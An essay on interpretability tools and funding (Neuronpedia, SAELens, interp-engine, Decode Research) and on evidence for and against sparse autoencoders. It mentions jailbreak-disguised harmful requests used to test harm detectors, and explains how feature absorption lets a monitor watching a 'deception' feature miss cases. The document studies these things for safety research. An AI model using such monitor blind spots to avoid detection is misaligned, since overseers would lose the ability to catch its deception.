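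The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, lists unspoken words that a model seems to be reasoning with. In July 2026, Neuronpedia demonstrated it on a Qwen model that can correctly answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has without writing out any steps. The lens listed "spiders" first. The site also offers views of more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

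All the live tools need software that can run a large model quickly and read or change the numbers inside it. Hugging Face's Transformers library gives access to those numbers but is slow. vLLM is faster but normally gives access only to the residual stream. In August 2026 Lin released interp-engine, which extends vLLM and now runs Neuronpedia's live tools.

It has 34 hook points, named places where a user can read or change activations. It uses the same names for every kind of model from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. The shared names make it easier for two researchers to confirm they are measuring the same thing, as Bloom and Marks had to do in 2024.

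*Introducing* (Lin, 2026) reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model. In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on the same model, interp-engine produced the same output about seven times faster. Throughput is the total work done in a given time, often for many requests at once, so a single user may notice a smaller gain. Lin planned to use the extra speed to host larger models, accept longer texts and raise each person's usage limit on the site.

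He also compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other programs on more than 50 models, and helped fix the errors he found in some of those programs. A calculator shows people who want to run interp-engine themselves which graphics card they need for a given model and set of hook points.

Neuronpedia started with neurons and returned to them in November 2026. On 9 November, it announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. A few weeks earlier, Cammarata had argued that most neurons are readable after all. Users can now look at both neurons and SAE features there.

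### The people and the money

Bloom and Lin co-founded Decode Research, and the Gemma Scope application named Curt Tigges as part of the team. Bloom was still at Decode when it submitted the application, some time after Gemma Scope came out in summer 2024. By April 2025 his profile on the forum LessWrong listed Decode as a past job. He had left to run the White Box Evaluations team at the UK AI Security Institute, where he now leads the Model Transparency team. He still uses Neuronpedia, and in May 2026 Lin and Chanin credited him with suggesting a new function for the natural language autoencoders.

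Tigges left too, and by November 2026 he was at Goodfire, where he was first author of a work on neurons. His departure worried Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. On Manifund, Nanda praised Lin's engineering and interfaces, but said that Tigges had been the main person at Decode with a research background. He thought an organisation that builds tools for researchers should have someone with that background.

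Nanda liked David Chanin's earlier research on SAEs, asked him to apply for a grant, and funded the application in full. He expected Chanin's research experience to complement Lin's engineering. By January 2026 Chanin was developing SAELens. He has since trained SAEs for newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and published them on Neuronpedia. He also created a benchmark with 16,000 artificial features, so researchers can compare the features an SAE finds with the known ones.

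Decode gives its software away and doesn't charge researchers for higher API limits, so it relies on grants and donations. Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI safety fund AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Decode also accepts public donations through an organisation called Ashgro. Some supporters have a direct interest in what Decode builds. Anthropic developed several of the methods on the site, and Nanda, who works at the company behind Gemma Scope, encouraged Decode to seek funding for its dashboards and expected to provide at least part of it. Of the three people named in the Gemma Scope application, only Lin is still at Decode.

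## When is building shared tools better than doing research directly?

Building a tool like SAELens can contribute more than running another experiment if many researchers need the tool, each would build a worse version alone, and the method it supports is worth studying.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher needs four weeks to write a private SAE trainer but only half a week to learn a shared one, so each user of the shared trainer saves three and a half weeks. Its builder spends 24 weeks writing it, because other people need documentation and tests, and another 26 weeks maintaining it. The trainer saves more time than it takes once it has 15 users. If a week of the builder's own research is worth two weeks of a typical user's, it needs 29 users. The saved time is worth little, though, if people spend it on a method that doesn't work.

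### Would researchers have managed without it?

Researchers clearly needed software for training SAEs, because several of them wrote it. Bloom and Marks each had a library by February 2024, and EleutherAI has another. So without SAELens, people wouldn't have had to start from nothing. Karvonen and colleagues, including Bloom, used Marks's dictionary_learning to train the SAEs for their benchmark. SAELens should therefore be judged by what it added to the other libraries, which may not be much for a user with ordinary needs.

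Bloom's experience supports the idea that people build worse tools alone. He missed the bug in his ghost gradients code, and a reader found it overnight. It might have survived for months in a private copy. But a mistake in a shared tool reaches everyone who uses it, so sharing only improves quality if some users check the tool and someone fixes what they find.

### Are SAEs worth studying?

A tool for a poor method mostly helps people waste time, and since 2025 researchers have raised serious doubts about SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested in 2025 whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chat model. They compared SAE features with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that multiply each number in an activation by a learned weight and add up the results. A probe learns its weights from labelled examples, here harmful and harmless requests.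 To make the task harder, the team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, and used different jailbreaks for training and for the final test.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when the team gave them an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

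The SAEs did help in one way, by showing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Linear probes might have relied on these differences instead of detecting harm, so the team removed them before the comparison and acknowledged that this slightly favoured the probes. Even so, the team stopped prioritising basic research on SAEs and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. Neel Nanda, who had mentored Bloom, was one of the authors.

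Smith and colleagues wouldn't have changed direction on this result alone. They also cited negative results from other groups, including Wu and colleagues' work on steering, which produced the AxBench benchmark. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting faults in a dataset, the use that had impressed the DeepMind team. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong simple method to compare them with.

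Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual scores distinguish good SAEs from partly random ones. They trained SAEs with some weights held at or near random starting values, and many scores barely changed. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for how well automatic explanations fitted their features, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a single feature. On a test of changing one fact about a place or person without disturbing others, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

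These results are less damaging than they look, because the closest matches mostly came from the mildest restriction. It let each feature's direction move away from its random start as long as the cosine similarity between them stayed at or above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) That leaves plenty of room to learn, since a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to its start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When the team froze the directions completely, the share of variation that one kind of SAE could reconstruct fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the fact-changing score also fell clearly. The single-feature test was much worse at distinguishing frozen SAEs from ordinary ones, and both scored 0.70 at one setting.

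The team also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 per cent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues said they were criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves.

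Recent results on neurons weaken the case for a library that trains SAEs, because using a model's own neurons doesn't require training a second network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token, which is a reason for caution.

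Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into readable components. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

SAEs still have defenders and uses. In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a new variant. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE features identified concepts significantly better than the same number of raw activation entries, though this is an easier test than comparing them with a full linear probe. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help explore mysterious failures, and mentioned promising signs in auditing models and suggesting hypotheses about text datasets.

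A linear probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can only use it to detect concepts they have already thought of. The negative results are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect known concepts, and against treating SAE features as a complete list of what a model represents. They are weaker evidence against using SAEs to discover concepts that researchers haven't thought of.

### Did shared tools expose the problems sooner?

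In *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Neuronpedia's founders said they were cautiously optimistic about SAEs and hoped that, if SAEs were bad, their work would help people "work that out ASAP". They suggested looking for faults in SAEs and comparing them with other techniques. Bloom and people close to him later did both.

Six months later, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, described feature absorption, a fault that changing an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't fix. For example, a model that can spell has to represent both the word "short" and the fact that it starts with S. Ideally an SAE would have a feature for each, and both would be active on "short". But training penalises total feature strength. If the two directions are perpendicular with length 1, and each feature has strength 1, the penalty is proportional to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them,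 with strength √2, gives the same reconstruction and reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The SAE therefore learns a "short" feature that includes "starts with S", and its "starts with S" feature stays off for that word.

They reproduced the fault in SAELens with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one could occur only alongside another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the SAE's feature for the general concept switched off whenever the specific one was present.

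The same thing happens in real models. One Gemma Scope SAE has a feature that detects words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines how often the feature is correct when it is active with how many of the S words it detects, and a perfect score is 1. This feature is inactive on "short", but a feature for forms of that word is active. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the first feature's, but the "short" feature is about five times as strong, so it supplies a similar amount of the information. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" feature's direction, switching that feature off no longer had much effect on the model's spelling.

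Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other people had published. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The researchers counted only cases where one absorbing feature clearly dominated, so they probably underestimated the problem. Absorption matters for safety because someone watching a "deception" feature could miss the cases that more specific features had absorbed. A feature dashboard wouldn't reveal those missed cases, since it shows only texts on which the feature is active.

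For SAEBench, a broader check, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds and scored them on eight measures, including absorption. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual sign of progress, didn't reliably bring better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other kinds but did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automatic explanations but increased absorption in most kinds of SAE.

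SAEBench became the standard test, but some of its measures turned out to be faulty. Chanin (2026) audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two. One, spurious correlation removal, measures how much switching off a few SAE features reduces a bias that a classifier has learned, such as that all doctors are men. The other, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether switching off the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category. When 500 features were switched off, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAE worse.

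The scores also varied from run to run. With 50 features switched off, one SAE averaged 0.094 on targeted probe perturbation over five runs. Chanin calculated that two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083, nearly the whole score, for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. The best measure used 113 datasets, up from five in the original version, but was still poor at distinguishing variants of the same kind of SAE.

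The two measures that Chanin rejected were among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs had done best. Other support for Matryoshka SAEs comes from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which extended SAELens to generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Some of these features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" does with "dog".

Matryoshka SAEs did best here too, with an F1 of about 0.88, but linear probes reached 0.974. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but were poor at finding the true features. The benchmark and SAEs are both built on the assumption that every feature is a single direction. An SAE that fails on the benchmark is therefore very unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds may still fail there, because real models may break that assumption. Chanin also used these artificial features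 in the audit of SAEBench, and found that its spurious correlation removal metric could give better SAEs lower scores.

All this supports the founders' answer fairly well. Chanin, Bloom and their co-authors used SAELens, Neuronpedia and published SAEs to find absorption, and Korznikov and colleagues used tests from SAEBench. Smith and colleagues pointed out that anyone can type a sentence into Neuronpedia and see that many of the active features don't match a clear explanation. But their main experiment used DeepMind's own SAEs and ordinary linear probes, so it might well have happened without Decode. Good tools also make a method easier to choose, so if the field over-invested in SAEs, SAELens and Neuronpedia may have contributed to that, while also helping people find the faults in SAEs.

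### Mentoring as another way to multiply effort

Bloom supervised the absorption project at LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, and was the last author on the paper. The four lead authors were junior researchers at LASR. The only mentoring his MATS profile mentions is at LASR. SAEBench came out of MATS, but Marks and Nanda supervised it, and Bloom helped build its infrastructure and some of its basic measures.

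David Chanin, one of the four, was a doctoral student at University College London. He helped turn the absorption test into one of SAEBench's eight measures, and the absorption paper credits him as a co-author of SAELens. He later joined Decode, took on developing SAELens, and wrote both SynthSAEBench and the audit. Bloom's mentoring therefore helped train a critic of SAEs who could also maintain the library after Bloom left.

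We can't tell how much of this was due to Bloom. Chanin was already a trained researcher and might have started working on SAEs without him, and one success is weak evidence of how mentoring usually turns out. Mentoring also reaches fewer people than software, since a mentor can supervise only a handful of projects at once. But if researchers stop using a method, the people who were mentored keep what they learned, while a library for that method may lose most of its value.

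### Upkeep, money and credit

Upkeep takes time away from research. Decode spent two months preparing Neuronpedia's code for release, and SAELens has had more than 200 versions. Bloom and Chanin both kept publishing while they worked on tools, but much of that work was on the same subject as the tools, which made it easier. A maintainer with unrelated research interests would probably lose more research to upkeep.

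Short grants are a poor fit for software that people expect to last. Research funded for a year can end with a finished paper. Neuronpedia became a research platform with one year of funding, but its permanent links work only as long as someone pays for the servers.

Building a tool can earn credit, but less reliably than writing a paper. Karvonen and colleagues listed Bloom, Lin and Tigges as equal contributors alongside the two project leaders, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cited SAELens as they would a paper. But someone who loads a published SAE with one line of code may cite only the people who trained it.

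Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, are a newer challenge to the case for shared tools. In the invented example, a shared trainer was worth building because a private one took four weeks. If an agent can produce a private one in half a week, the shared trainer saves no time, though it may still prevent errors. The ghost-gradient bug didn't crash the program, and the SAEs looked good, so a researcher could easily accept an agent's code with the same bug.

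Agents do much less to make large models cheaper to run or to make it easier for researchers to agree on a test. They may even make shared data more useful. Shone and Dunlap sometimes used a Claude agent to choose neurons by reading their automatic descriptions and the texts that activated them most, which is the kind of information Neuronpedia publishes. Cammarata wants researchers to test explanations of neurons with experiments "at agentic scale". Agents that run thousands of such experiments will need records they can look up.

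### Which conditions favour each choice?

Building a shared tool is a good choice when several people are already writing the same code and no existing version is adequate. The case is stronger when most of the work is computing or collecting data, because easier programming doesn't remove that work. It also helps if the tool can stay useful after researchers move on from the method it was built for. Neuronpedia could add neurons because researchers need to look up examples whatever they are studying, while SAELens depends much more on continued interest in SAEs. The tool also needs someone willing to take over when its founders leave.

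Direct research makes more sense when a small experiment could show whether a method works at all. Comparing SAEs with linear probes in early 2024 might have changed what people wanted from SAE software. Research is also better when someone has a good question that nobody else is pursuing, or when an existing library needs only a small addition.

A researcher doesn't have to choose between building tools and doing research all at once. Bloom wrote his first SAE library for his own experiments, so it would have been useful to him even if nobody else had adopted it. He could then see whether other people wanted it before spending much time on documentation and support.

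No one has run a controlled comparison, for example by giving similar grants to toolmakers and researchers and following the results. Bloom's career can't substitute for one. His SAEs attracted far more interest than his work on grid worlds, but he had also changed subject, gained experience and found mentors, and he released them just as interest in SAEs was growing.
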